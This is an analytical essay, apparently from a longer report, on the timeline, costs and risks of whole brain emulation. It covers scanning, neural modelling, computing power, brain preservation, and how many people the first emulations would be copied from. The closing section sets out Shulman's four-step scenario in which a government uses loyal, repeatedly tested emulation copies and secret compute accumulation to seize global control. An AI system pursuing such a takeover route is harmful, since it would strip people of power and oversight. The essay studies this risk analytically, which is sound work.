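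Some results hold in all three versions. Emulation before 2040 is unlikely, at 10 per cent even with the Nordhaus data. The chance of emulation rises from almost nothing to a half or more within a few decades, and the middle half of the successful runs spans 27 years in both S-curve versions and 28 in the exponential one. An overshoot above 1 can occur only if scanning or neural modelling comes last. The median arrival year, the chance that emulation never arrives and the most likely last milestone all depend on the hardware curve.

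### Guesses and omissions

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three versions use the same guesses about scanning and neural modelling. Sandberg says that the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses" and that readers should treat its predictions very cautiously. The model also assumes that neural modelling can succeed. There would be no arrival date to predict if brains did something that no computer could reproduce, or if scans missed something essential.

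There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and equates this with roughly level 7, at which a model tracks protein concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom put that level at 10²⁶ FLOPS, which is about 10²⁰ MIPS. If the wrong unit appears only in the text, the results aren't affected. If it is also in the program, the simulation requires around a million times too much computing power for emulation, so its dates are too late and computing power is too often the last requirement met.

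In the model, scanning and neural modelling have the same starting year but otherwise do not affect each other. In reality, better scans would give neuroscientists more data, and better models would help show which details a scan has to record. Sandberg suggests adding this feedback. It would probably make the slowest modelling dates earlier, which would reduce the overshoot and make computing power the last milestone more often.

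The simulation also sets no budget for scanning. The project must wait until it can afford its computers, but it gets its scanner free as soon as the technology works. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain would cost about $4 billion with an optimised version of today's cheaper method, which is four times the largest computing budget in the simulation. If scanning also had to wait for money, it would come last in more than 8 per cent of runs.

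The simulation may also leave out some requirements. *Will We Hit a Wall?*, a paper on forecasting emulation, argues that most forecasts cover only part of the network of technologies that emulation needs, and that a slow technology in the neglected part could hold up everything else. Emulation arrives only when the last requirement is met, so adding another requirement can delay arrival but never bring it forward.

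AI that does research would instead bring emulation forward, and Sandberg's model leaves it out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulation would take at least a year or so even if AGI already existed. Neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature before experiments on them can begin, so working out and checking the rules by which they change would take 3 to 12 months. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to follow one another. Using this estimate in Sandberg's model would replace two research times that often run to decades with a total of a year or two from the arrival of AGI. With enough computing power, an AGI built in the early 2030s could then lead to emulation before 2040, and the low probability that all three versions of the model give to emulation in the 2030s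 would no longer hold.

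## Scanning brains before or after neural modelling works

The order of the milestones also affects how many different people the first emulations are copies of. If laboratories can scan brains long before they can model them, they may have thousands of scans ready when the first model works. If scanning comes last, they may have only one.

Eckersley and Sandberg favour early scanning because it would increase the initial population of emulations, but they call this prediction "weaker and more scenario-dependent" than their case for early emulation. They do not explain in their abstract why a larger population would be safer, or in which scenarios it would be more dangerous. The effect on safety depends partly on whether a larger population means more emulations or more templates.

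The number of emulations depends mainly on computing power. A laboratory with a single scan can fill all its computers with copies, and thousands more scans would not increase the number it can run. Early scanning therefore increases the number of different people who can be emulated, but usually not the total number of emulations. The number of scans would limit that total only if the law, or the people scanned, allowed just one copy of each person.

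Scanning brains first adds templates only if it happens well before neural modelling works. Scanning before anyone has system-level understanding is not enough, because a brain scanned the day before the first emulation ran could also meet that condition, and by then no stock of scans would have built up.

Sandberg warns that if scanning comes last, a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper about the moral value of copied minds, explains why this would be cheap.

 

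An emulation made from one scan can be copied any number of times, and any work engineers do to make it faster or more efficient benefits every copy. *Replication Ethics* therefore predicts that making N copies of one person will be easier than emulating N different people. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a commercial version in which an owner trains one emulation to do a job and copies it a million times.

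### A million emulations from 3 templates or 10,000

Suppose a million emulations are running, with equal numbers of copies of each template. Suppose also that one person in a hundred has a trait that developers cannot detect and that would make their copies dangerous, such as a readiness to seize power. The table compares a population copied from 3 people with one copied from 10,000, assuming the templates are chosen randomly and independently.

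| | 3 templates | 10,000 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of each person | About 333,000 | 100 |
| Average number of dangerous emulations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous emulation | 3% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that a third or more are dangerous | 3% | Almost zero |
| Templates whose copies form a majority | 2 | 5,001 |

The average number of dangerous emulations is the same in both populations. With 3 templates there are probably none, but there is a 3 per cent chance of at least 333,000. With 10,000 templates there will almost certainly be some, usually between 8,000 and 12,000. More templates are therefore safer if serious harm takes a large group acting together, as seizing control of a country might. Fewer are safer if one emulation could cause a catastrophe alone, for instance by designing a pathogen.

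Developers could also screen 3 people much more thoroughly than 10,000. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) compares the choice to selecting the first astronauts and recommends somebody of a suitable age, with no brain injury or mental disorder, who knows AI research well and understands its risks. If such screening reduced the chance of a dangerous trait from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that any of the 3 people's emulations would be dangerous would fall to 0.3 per cent.

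Some flaws come from the neural model rather than the person scanned. If the model contains a wrong learning rule, all million emulations have the fault, however many people they came from. Emulations of many different people might still give earlier warning of it, because some could deteriorate faster than others.

All 333,000 copies of one person also start with the same friends, politics and grudges, so an argument or threat that works on one may work on the rest. If copies of the same person always voted together, two of the three groups could outvote the third. In the population with 10,000 templates, a majority would need the copies of at least 5,001 people to agree. That would encourage bargaining, though less so if all the templates came from one army or one company's staff.

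More templates could make the economic shock larger, even if the number of emulations stayed the same. Copies of only three people would have to learn most jobs from scratch, which would slow their spread through the economy. Ten thousand templates could include experienced surgeons, lawyers and chip designers, whose copies could start work in many trades at once.

A large stock of scans does not guarantee a varied population either, because owners choose which ones to run. Ecologists measure variety with the inverse Simpson index:

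effective number of templates = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is one template's share of the population. If half of the million emulations were copies of one person and the other half came equally from the remaining 9,999, the effective number would be about 4.

A larger stock of scans also lets owners choose people with more extreme traits. If obedience follows a bell curve, the most obedient of 3 random people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the most obedient of 10,000 is about 3.85 above it. An owner who wanted a compliant workforce could therefore find a more obedient person in the larger stock and copy only them.

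### Brains already in storage

Preservation companies already store, or plan to store, brains that nobody can yet emulate, with the aim of saving the people they came from. *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, presents preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death.

Nectome, an American start-up, has promoted the idea since 2018. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit that year to become the 25th person on its waiting list. Costandi reported in *Afterlife* (October 2026) that Nectome still did not provide the service.

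Research on brain preservation is further along than the service itself. In a 2026 experiment on pigs, Nectome researchers found intact cell membranes and clearly defined synapses when they worked within the required time (Future Timeline, 2026). They could also trace nerve fibres through three-dimensional images, which suggests that most of the wiring survived. They recovered no brain activity or memory. *Less Dead*, Nectome's announcement of its method, goes further, claiming that the procedure preserves every synapse and that a body stored cold would remain stable for hundreds of years.

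Sparks, another preservation organisation, says in a reply in the online discussion *Nectome All That I Know* that it does not rely only on pumping fixative through the blood vessels. It says its procedure is closer to one that human brain banks have already tested.

Preserving a brain's wiring may not be enough to preserve its memories. MIT ended a subcontract connected with Nectome in 2018. Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome* (2018) reported that MIT was cautious because neuroscientists could not yet tell whether any method preserves all the kinds of molecules involved in memory. The pig images partly address this doubt by showing structure, but they cannot show that every necessary molecule survived.

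For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American physicians how likely preservation under ideal conditions was to keep enough information for revival. The median answer was 25.5 per cent. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because they knew the evidence or because people already enthusiastic about preservation read more about it. Few physicians specialise in how brains store memories, so the survey is better evidence of medical opinion than of the true probability.

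If a preservation method loses something essential, it probably does so in every brain. A store of 10,000 brains might then yield no usable templates. Using several methods would reduce this risk.

Laboratories that scan brains before neural modelling works do not yet know which details the model will need. A scan that recorded the shapes of neurons but missed a crucial protein might be useless, and if scanning destroyed the brain, nobody could scan it again. If laboratories preserve the tissue instead, they can wait to scan it until they know what to measure, provided the fixative has kept those details.

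However, a preserved brain must be scanned before it can serve as a template. If neural modelling succeeded while 10,000 preserved brains were still unscanned, the number of available templates would depend on how quickly and cheaply laboratories could scan them. If each scan cost $1 billion, for example, scanning them all would cost $10 trillion.

The supply of brains would be much less of a problem. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* puts annual deaths at 57 million, so 10,000 preserved brains would be about one in 5,700 of a single year's deaths. They would not be a representative sample, because most would come from old or terminally ill people who wanted preservation and could get it. Their professional skills might be decades out of date by the time anyone ran their emulations, so employers might prefer to scan somebody younger.

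### Consent and ownership

Someone who agrees to donate their body to science has not clearly agreed to let anyone emulate their mind. The first human brain that Nectome preserved raises this problem. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reported that the company's team waited for weeks in Portland, Oregon, to buy a freshly deceased body. They obtained an elderly woman's body through Aeternitas, a company that arranges donations to science, and began preserving her brain two and a half hours after her death.

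Nectome's later clients would at least know what the company hopes to do. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026) reposted a news article in which Nectome's Borys Wróbel explained that clients would have to donate their brains and bodies to scientific research. The company would keep them indefinitely in the hope that someone could eventually read out the information. That still leaves several permissions to settle, since a client might agree to a scan but not to an emulation, or to one emulation living as their successor but not to a million working for strangers.

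People can ask an emulation what it wants only after someone has run it. In a talk about his book, Hanson noted that people would have to convince the emulation that it was one, because it would remember being human a moment earlier. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* quotes Sandberg's concern that an emulation could have rights but be unable to express its wishes, leaving others to decide whether to switch it off or store it indefinitely. The article also warns that, without legal protection, an emulation could count as a non-person, and others could edit it destructively.

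Ownership of the scans affects the case for diversity as well as the rights of the people in storage. If one company controls 10,000 scans, it can decide which of them to run, what they work on and whether they may deal with one another. The population might include many different people while the company holds all the power. If each client, or a trustee, controls the client's scan, the company cannot turn the whole stock into a workforce without their agreement. But a consent rule would reduce the number of scans available to copy, and the people most willing to allow unlimited copying might resemble one another.

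### Diversity and a gradual start

Eckersley and Sandberg's two preferences can conflict. If neural modelling takes a long time, laboratories can collect scans in the meantime, but computers also improve, so the first emulations may arrive in enormous numbers. Electricity might not limit their numbers, because in Sandberg's simulation, emulations use very little power in runs where neural modelling comes last and late.

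Let S, M and H be the years in which scanning, neural modelling and affordable computing arrive. The time available for collecting scans and the time that computers spend waiting are

collection time = max(M, H) − S,

waiting time = max(S, M) − H,

counting any negative result as zero. The table uses invented dates, 500 scans a year and computing power per dollar that doubles every two years. K is the number of emulations that the original price of one buys on arrival.

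| Order | S | M | H | First emulation | Scans collected | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning last | 2060 | 2040 | 2040 | 2060 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Modelling last, long wait | 2040 | 2060 | 2040 | 2060 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Modelling last, short wait | 2040 | 2045 | 2040 | 2045 | 2,500 | 6 |
| Computing last | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2060 | 10,000 | 1 |

Scanning brains earlier does not by itself increase the overhang. If the other two dates stay fixed, it either shortens the time between affordable computing and the first emulation or leaves it unchanged. For example, moving scanning from 2060 to 2040, with modelling delayed to 2060, provides 10,000 templates at the same K. The conflict arises when people delay neural modelling to collect more scans, because once computing is affordable, each two-year delay adds 1,000 scans but doubles K.

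In this example, the stock of scans grows linearly while K grows exponentially, so a short wait gives much of the diversity with little of the suddenness. A five-year wait provides a quarter as many scans as a 20-year wait, but K is only 6 instead of 1,000.

That trade-off looks worse if scanning capacity also grows exponentially. If capacity doubled every two years and produced a total of 10,000 scans after 20 years, only about 46 would exist after five. But 46 templates would still greatly reduce the danger of one dominant group. If each template again had a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous trait, and all were copied equally often, the chance that a third of the population had the trait would be close to zero. Most of the protection against a dominant group therefore comes from the first few dozen templates, and waiting decades for thousands more would add little to that protection.

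Both aims are easiest to meet if scanning comes early and computing power comes last, because scans can then accumulate without a computing overhang. They are also compatible if neural modelling succeeds soon after computing becomes affordable. In either case, laboratories need to scan a reasonably varied group of people before the first emulation works, and no single owner can be allowed to fill the available computers with copies of one person.

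## Which milestone is furthest from being reached in 2026

Neural modelling is the furthest off. Nobody has built a model of any animal's whole brain that learns as the animal does, not even for a worm whose wiring neuroscientists mapped forty years ago. By contrast, laboratories broadly know how to scan a human brain, although the first scan could cost between a few billion and a hundred billion dollars. Enough computing power for one emulation probably exists already.

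### Scanning

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the first map of a whole nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. The largest finished map, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers the brain and ventral nerve cord (the counterpart of the spinal cord) of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that this map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

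The table shows how far mapping has got in five animals, mostly using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, with about ten further datasets from individual worms |
| Fruit fly | 166,000, including the nerve cord | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished |
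| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex (0.2 per cent of the brain), with about 120,000 neurons, few of them proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex (less than a millionth of the brain), with 104 neurons fully proofread |

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly. The record number of neurons mapped has doubled roughly every 4.4 years since 1986, and at that rate a complete human map is more than 80 years away. Progress has been faster since 2020, when the record was 25,000 neurons, in half of a female fly's brain. At the pace since then, a human map would take about 40 years. These figures show how large the remaining gap is, but they are not forecasts, because a well-funded project could move much faster.

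Until recently, proofreading was the main expense in mapping a brain. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, which estimated that twenty electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Google researchers have since released PATHFINDER, a program for tracing neurons that reduces proofreading about 80-fold. If the cost fell by the same factor, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $90–260 million, roughly as much as imaging it.

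Schons now sees a route to a map of a whole mouse brain in about five years. He has given two estimates of its cost, $100 million and the low hundreds of millions. He estimates that a human brain would cost about 1,000 times as much, or roughly $100 billion for the first map. Each later map would cost tens of billions because laboratories could reuse the microscopes.

The 2026 memo's estimate of about $4 billion for a human scan is more optimistic because it combines two methods that nobody has yet made work together. The best expansion microscopy for tracing neurons resolves about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, but a single microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain that way. Faster microscopes could reduce this to 16,000 years, or one year with 16,000 microscopes, but so far they have worked only at resolutions too coarse to trace every neuron. Electron microscopes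 already have the resolution, but the memo's estimate for a scan with them is also about $100 billion.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to trace by giving each one its own combination of marker proteins. A computer can then match two pieces of the same cell even if it has failed to trace the connection between them. But neurons must be alive to make these proteins, so the method cannot help with brains already in storage. Using it on a human template would mean altering the person's brain cells before the scan.

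The finished maps also leave out most of the brain's chemistry, because they come from electron microscopes. They often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells. Expansion microscopy can label four to six proteins at a time, and perhaps 20 if technicians stain the tissue repeatedly. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. If so, a human scan would take many more rounds of imaging, and laboratories would have to repeat much of their mapping.

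The scanning milestone is still far off, but researchers can measure their progress towards it in cubic millimetres and dollars. They have no comparable measure for neural modelling, because nobody knows how much biological detail a model needs.

### Neural models of worms and flies

The worm shows how much work can remain after scanning. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most complete models so far. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. Signals pass between the brain and the body in both directions. The virtual worm reproduces a real worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical.

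Zhao and colleagues tested the model at three scales. They compared five simulated neurons with electrical recordings from real ones, and the simulated worm's movements with those of living worms. They also compared how strongly pairs of neurons were active together in the model and in recordings, and found a mean squared error of 0.076. They had adjusted the synapses to reproduce the recorded activity, so this last result shows that the model can fit known data but not that it can predict new data.

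BAAIWorm lacks more than half of the real worm's neurons and most of its behaviours. The simulation's synapses have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn, whereas a real worm can learn to associate a smell with food. No worm simulation includes neuropeptides, the signalling molecules that neurons release to influence one another more widely, though the worm's genes encode more than 300 of them.

These omissions probably matter, because a wiring map does not fully predict how signals travel. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

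The worm may be unusually hard to model for its size. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of the sharp pulses common in mammals. Its head also swings so quickly that microscopes have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it crawls freely. Even when it is held still, they have recorded only about half. So the failure to model its 300 neurons does not mean that every larger brain will be proportionally harder, though it does show that a model does not always follow soon after a wiring map.

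Fruit flies offer better evidence that wiring alone can reproduce some behaviour. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 fly neurons, all with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses in the wiring map and adjusted only one number, a scale factor for all synapses. They set this factor so that strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons brought a feeding motor neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate.

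The model correctly predicted 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mainly about feeding and grooming. For example, it predicted which neurons a taste signal would activate, and whether silencing a particular neuron would prevent the response. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable parameter, but the tests covered selected questions about a few circuits, so the score does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce. The simulated neurons did not fire unless stimulated, and the model had no gap junctions, no learning and almost none of the slower chemical signalling.

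In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems gave this model a virtual body. Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) announced that the embodied fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but described no test of it that produced this figure. The figure matches the score of the earlier model, which had no body. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, gives no accuracy figure. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, also worked on the embodied fly.

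The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean simulated dust from its antennae, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program goes through four steps:

1. It turns events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
2. It calculates how that activity spreads through the brain model.
3. It reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.
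4. It passes those commands to separate controllers, which move the legs and other parts, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

Much of the simulated fly's realistic movement, including how it walks, comes from software outside the brain model. Eon Systems used controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate walking flies, and chose by hand how strongly each brain signal would affect them. A fly has more than 1,000 command neurons, but the program reads only a handful. The simulated fly's visual system is connected to the brain model but has little effect on what the fly does. The company compares its approach to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That may be a reasonable way to test a brain model.

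Eon Systems also lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger as largely missing. Andregg says the fly cannot form long-term memories but still calls it "a real uploaded animal". The fly does not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of even a minimal emulation, which requires changing connections and interacting chemical signals.

Eon's wiring map covered only the brain, so the company could not trace the motor neurons in the nerve cord. Newer maps help fill this gap. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* on 8 June 2026, that traces its links with the rest of the body. The September map of the male fly also links the senses to the neurons that control movement, and researchers can compare it with a female's. Both maps give modellers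 a better starting point, though neither is a working model.

After the September release, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of one said it was overtrained on a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw. Others put a flexible AI system on top of the wiring map, so the AI could produce the behavior whether or not the map was accurate. Mineault added that even a complete map omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

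For mice, modellers have simulated only parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. A Stanford University project will build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training AI on brain imaging. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. One of its main methods is functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and cannot pick out single neurons. Even if the twin predicts brain activity well, it will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

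### Why learning is so hard to model

A model without learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but to keep working like a person for weeks, a model needs the rules by which activity permanently changes synapses. To find these rules, researchers would ideally watch the same synapses in a living brain for days, recording the signals they receive and the molecules they contain. Current methods cannot do this. Electron and expansion microscopy can show a synapse in enough detail, but only in dead tissue, so they capture each synapse at only one moment.

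Researchers can instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, wait, then preserve and examine them. Each sample shows the neurons at only one moment, so researchers need many similar samples to work out a sequence of changes. They also need to vary the type of neuron, the pattern of signals and the surrounding chemicals. A rule that holds in a dish may fail in a brain, where hormones, sleep and thousands of other neurons affect the result.

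The cost depends on how many combinations matter. The memo estimates about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. A million might be enough if researchers could study each of the brain's 100 to 1,000 neuron types separately. If the types influence one another's learning in complicated ways, even a hundred million might be too few. Nobody has yet tried to find the complete rules for one type.

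Computer simulations of individual molecules could replace some experiments, but they currently require even more resources. Simulating ten seconds of one signalling process in one tiny branch of a neuron takes roughly 2,400 hours on a single processor core. Lasting changes in a synapse take minutes or hours and involve several such processes.

Recording more brain activity would help test a model but would not solve the problem quickly either. The largest recordings follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would give 17.2 trillion readings a second, 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical limits will keep whole-brain recordings of mammals out of reach for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to learn from small animals how structure determines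 function, then apply those lessons to scans of human brains.

In September 2026 a team led by Columbia University published a map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain and combined it with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped with the mapping, describe the result as the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. The study shows that a static map can help explain learning, at least in one specialised circuit.

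### Computing power

The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. Its central estimate is 20,000 chips, which would cost about $40,000 an hour to rent at $2 per chip per hour.

The estimate starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed human brain model, which needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. An H100 can perform only about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this work, because the circuits that make it fast at AI do not suit brain simulation. The calculations alone would take about 209,000 H100s.

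Moving the data would take far more chips. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. If it updated all 170 trillion synapses at every step, the chips would have to read about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. One H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the model would need about nine million of them.

Most of these updates would change nothing, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. An "event-driven" simulation updates a synapse only when a pulse reaches it. According to the memo, this should reduce the calculations 10- to 50-fold in practice and the flow of data by much more.

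Memory capacity then becomes the limit, because the chips must store every synapse even when it is inactive. With the extra values needed for learning, the model is about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes about 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 40,000. The memo's lower estimates of 20,000 and 10,000 chips are based on the assumption that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work without them, so 40,000 is the safer figure.

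Schons also estimates about 20,000 chips, but for the simplest type of neuron model. His estimate is not strong independent support, since he led the project that produced the 2025 report the memo relies on. It does suggest that simplifying the neurons saves few chips if the model still has to store every synapse.

Each step must finish before the next can start, which again limits the running speed. At five times human speed, a step must finish in 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves about 9 microseconds for exchanging signals with the other chips. At ten times human speed, a step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less time than updating the neurons takes. Using more chips would shorten the calculations but increase the communication. At 100 times human speed, a step would last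 1 microsecond, about the time a signal takes to cross the network and return.

No existing simulation comes close to the memo's limit of five times human speed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of human speed. They ran about five minutes of brain time, which takes ten hours at that speed. They gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. Newer chips and event-driven methods should help, but reaching the limit would take a 600-fold speedup, and nobody has tested event-driven methods on so many chips.

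Computing could also be further off than these figures suggest. The 2008 roadmap estimated that an electrophysiological model would need 10²² FLOPS. Without event-driven savings, that would take about 150 million H100s, probably more than exist. The case that computing is nearly ready therefore assumes that a fairly coarse model is enough, and only better neural modelling can show whether it is.

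### How many emulations today's chips could run

The memo's count of the world's AI chips comes from a forecast made for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI. The forecast total is equivalent to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips to run at human speed, the 2026 total could run 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of those chips could run 20.

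Spending figures suggest that 40 million H100-equivalents may be too high. At the rate Epoch AI reported for late 2025, buyers would spend $240 billion in 2026. To add 22 million H100-equivalents with that money, they would have to pay only about $11,000 for each. If the price were $25,000, they would add about 10 million, and the total of 28 million could run 1,400 emulations. Higher spending or cheaper chips would bring the total closer to 40 million. Either way, today's hardware could run a few thousand emulations at most, and only if AI companies gave up nearly all their computers.

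The following calculation uses round numbers and does not appear in any published source. Suppose that neural modelling and scanning both succeeded today, and that an H100-class chip costs $25,000. The chips for one emulation would cost $500 million, excluding networks, buildings and electricity, so $1 million would buy 0.002 of an emulation. Across the memo's full range of chip counts, $1 million would buy between 0.001 and 0.004 of an emulation.

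In Sandberg's 2014 simulation, overshoot ranged from 0.001 to 1 in runs where computing power came last, and today's overshoot is near the bottom of that range. Only about one in ten of the simulated project budgets would reach $500 million. If the other two milestones arrived now, emulation would begin with a few expensive copies and almost no overhang.

A long wait would change this. The table shows the effect of three rates of hardware progress. The fastest, 49 per cent a year, is Epoch AI's recent figure for growth in AI chip performance per dollar. The last two columns start from 2,000 emulations in 2026 and assume the world keeps replacing its AI chips without spending more on them.

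| Growth in hardware per dollar | Emulations per $1 million, 2036 | Emulations per $1 million, 2046 | Emulations on all AI chips, 2036 | Emulations on all AI chips, 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 0.02 | 0.2 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 0.06 | 2 | 64,000 | 2 million |
| 49 per cent a year | 0.1 | 6 | 110,000 | 6 million |

The slower rates may be the better guide, because Epoch AI's figure measures how fast chips calculate, whereas an emulation mainly needs memory, which may not become cheaper as quickly. But the figures in the last two columns would be too low if spending on chips kept rising.

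The chips for one emulation cost $500 million today. Their price would fall to about $1 million, Sandberg's threshold for competing with human workers, in about 2042 at the fastest rate in the table, 2044 at the middle rate and 2053 at the slowest. Emulation would start gradually if it arrived before chips reached that price, and with an overhang if it arrived long after.

### Forecasts for the first human emulation

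Schons's dates for the first human emulation fall on both sides of that line. He expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, within three to eight years if about $100 million is invested. If that succeeds, he estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that the first human one would arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions.

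He calls these estimates optimistic and gives them very wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the end of the century. His estimates are also for a generic human brain, and an emulation with one person's memories would be even harder. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a few large grants or a failed project could shift the dates considerably.

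Schons doubts that AI will greatly shorten this timetable, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them slow experiments on living tissue. AI has already removed much of the cost of proofreading, but it cannot make neurons grow faster. An AGI might still finish the remaining research in a few years, a case his estimates do not cover.

At the growth rates in the table, a million dollars would buy between 0.3 and 13 emulations if the first human emulation arrived in 2048, and between about 30 and 40,000 if it arrived 20 years later. If it arrived near the end of the century, the number would depend almost entirely on whether computers had stopped improving.

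Scanning could still come last if researchers solved neural modelling on small animals before anyone paid for a human scan. In that case too, enough computing power would be available before the scan was finished. Computing power will be the last milestone only if scanning and neural modelling arrive unusually soon, or if emulating the brain requires a much more detailed model than the 2025 report assumes.

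## How many fast copies could lead to catastrophe

If neural modelling comes last, as now seems likely, owners could soon run emulations in large numbers, at high speeds, or both. A government or company might use them to seize power. Emulations might also take people's jobs and later their property. The emulations themselves might suffer on a vast scale.

### Seizing power

In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman argued about the danger of a takeover, in the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought the first success would attract enormous investment. He could imagine only a few ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. The leader would also want to sell emulations early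 for the revenue, even if sales helped rivals learn its secrets. The winning firm might make trillions of dollars, and its country might become as dominant as Britain after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not expect either to take over the world.

Shulman thought a government could do so if it ran the project the way America built the atomic bomb. His scenario has four steps.

1. A state that controls a large share of the world's computers develops emulation and scans only experts whose loyalty it trusts.
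2. It tests that loyalty exhaustively on copies, destroying some in the process. If later copies start to change their views, it replaces them from saved versions.
3. It fills its server farms with copies. Some control military robots and watch the population, while others improve the technology at a thousand or a million times human speed.
4. After billions of person-years of research, it extends its control to the rest of the planet.

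The result would be a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. Shulman thought a private firm might begin working toward the same result by selling books, music and games made by its emulations, without revealing their source, and spending the income on more computers. It could also make secret deals with billionaires and chief executives who had server farms. He expected that a government would nationalise the firm if it found out.

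Hanson replied that a company would choose people who earned high wages and stayed sane as emulations, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He said their copies would quarrel, as twins and political factions do. He also denied that a lead in making emulations would grow by itself, since a company could invest its profits in research but wealthy rivals could invest in research too.

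Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its emulated researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson answered that the leader gives up the rent it could have charged for each emulation it uses for research, so its researchers are not really cheaper. This is right once emulations are on sale. But while the leader keeps its method secret, there is no market, and rivals cannot buy emulated researchers. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how long it keeps the secret and how much it can do in that time.

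The table lists the assumptions on which Shulman and Hanson differed.

| Question | Shulman | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the leading project? | A government, or people with a common ideology | A company seeking profit |
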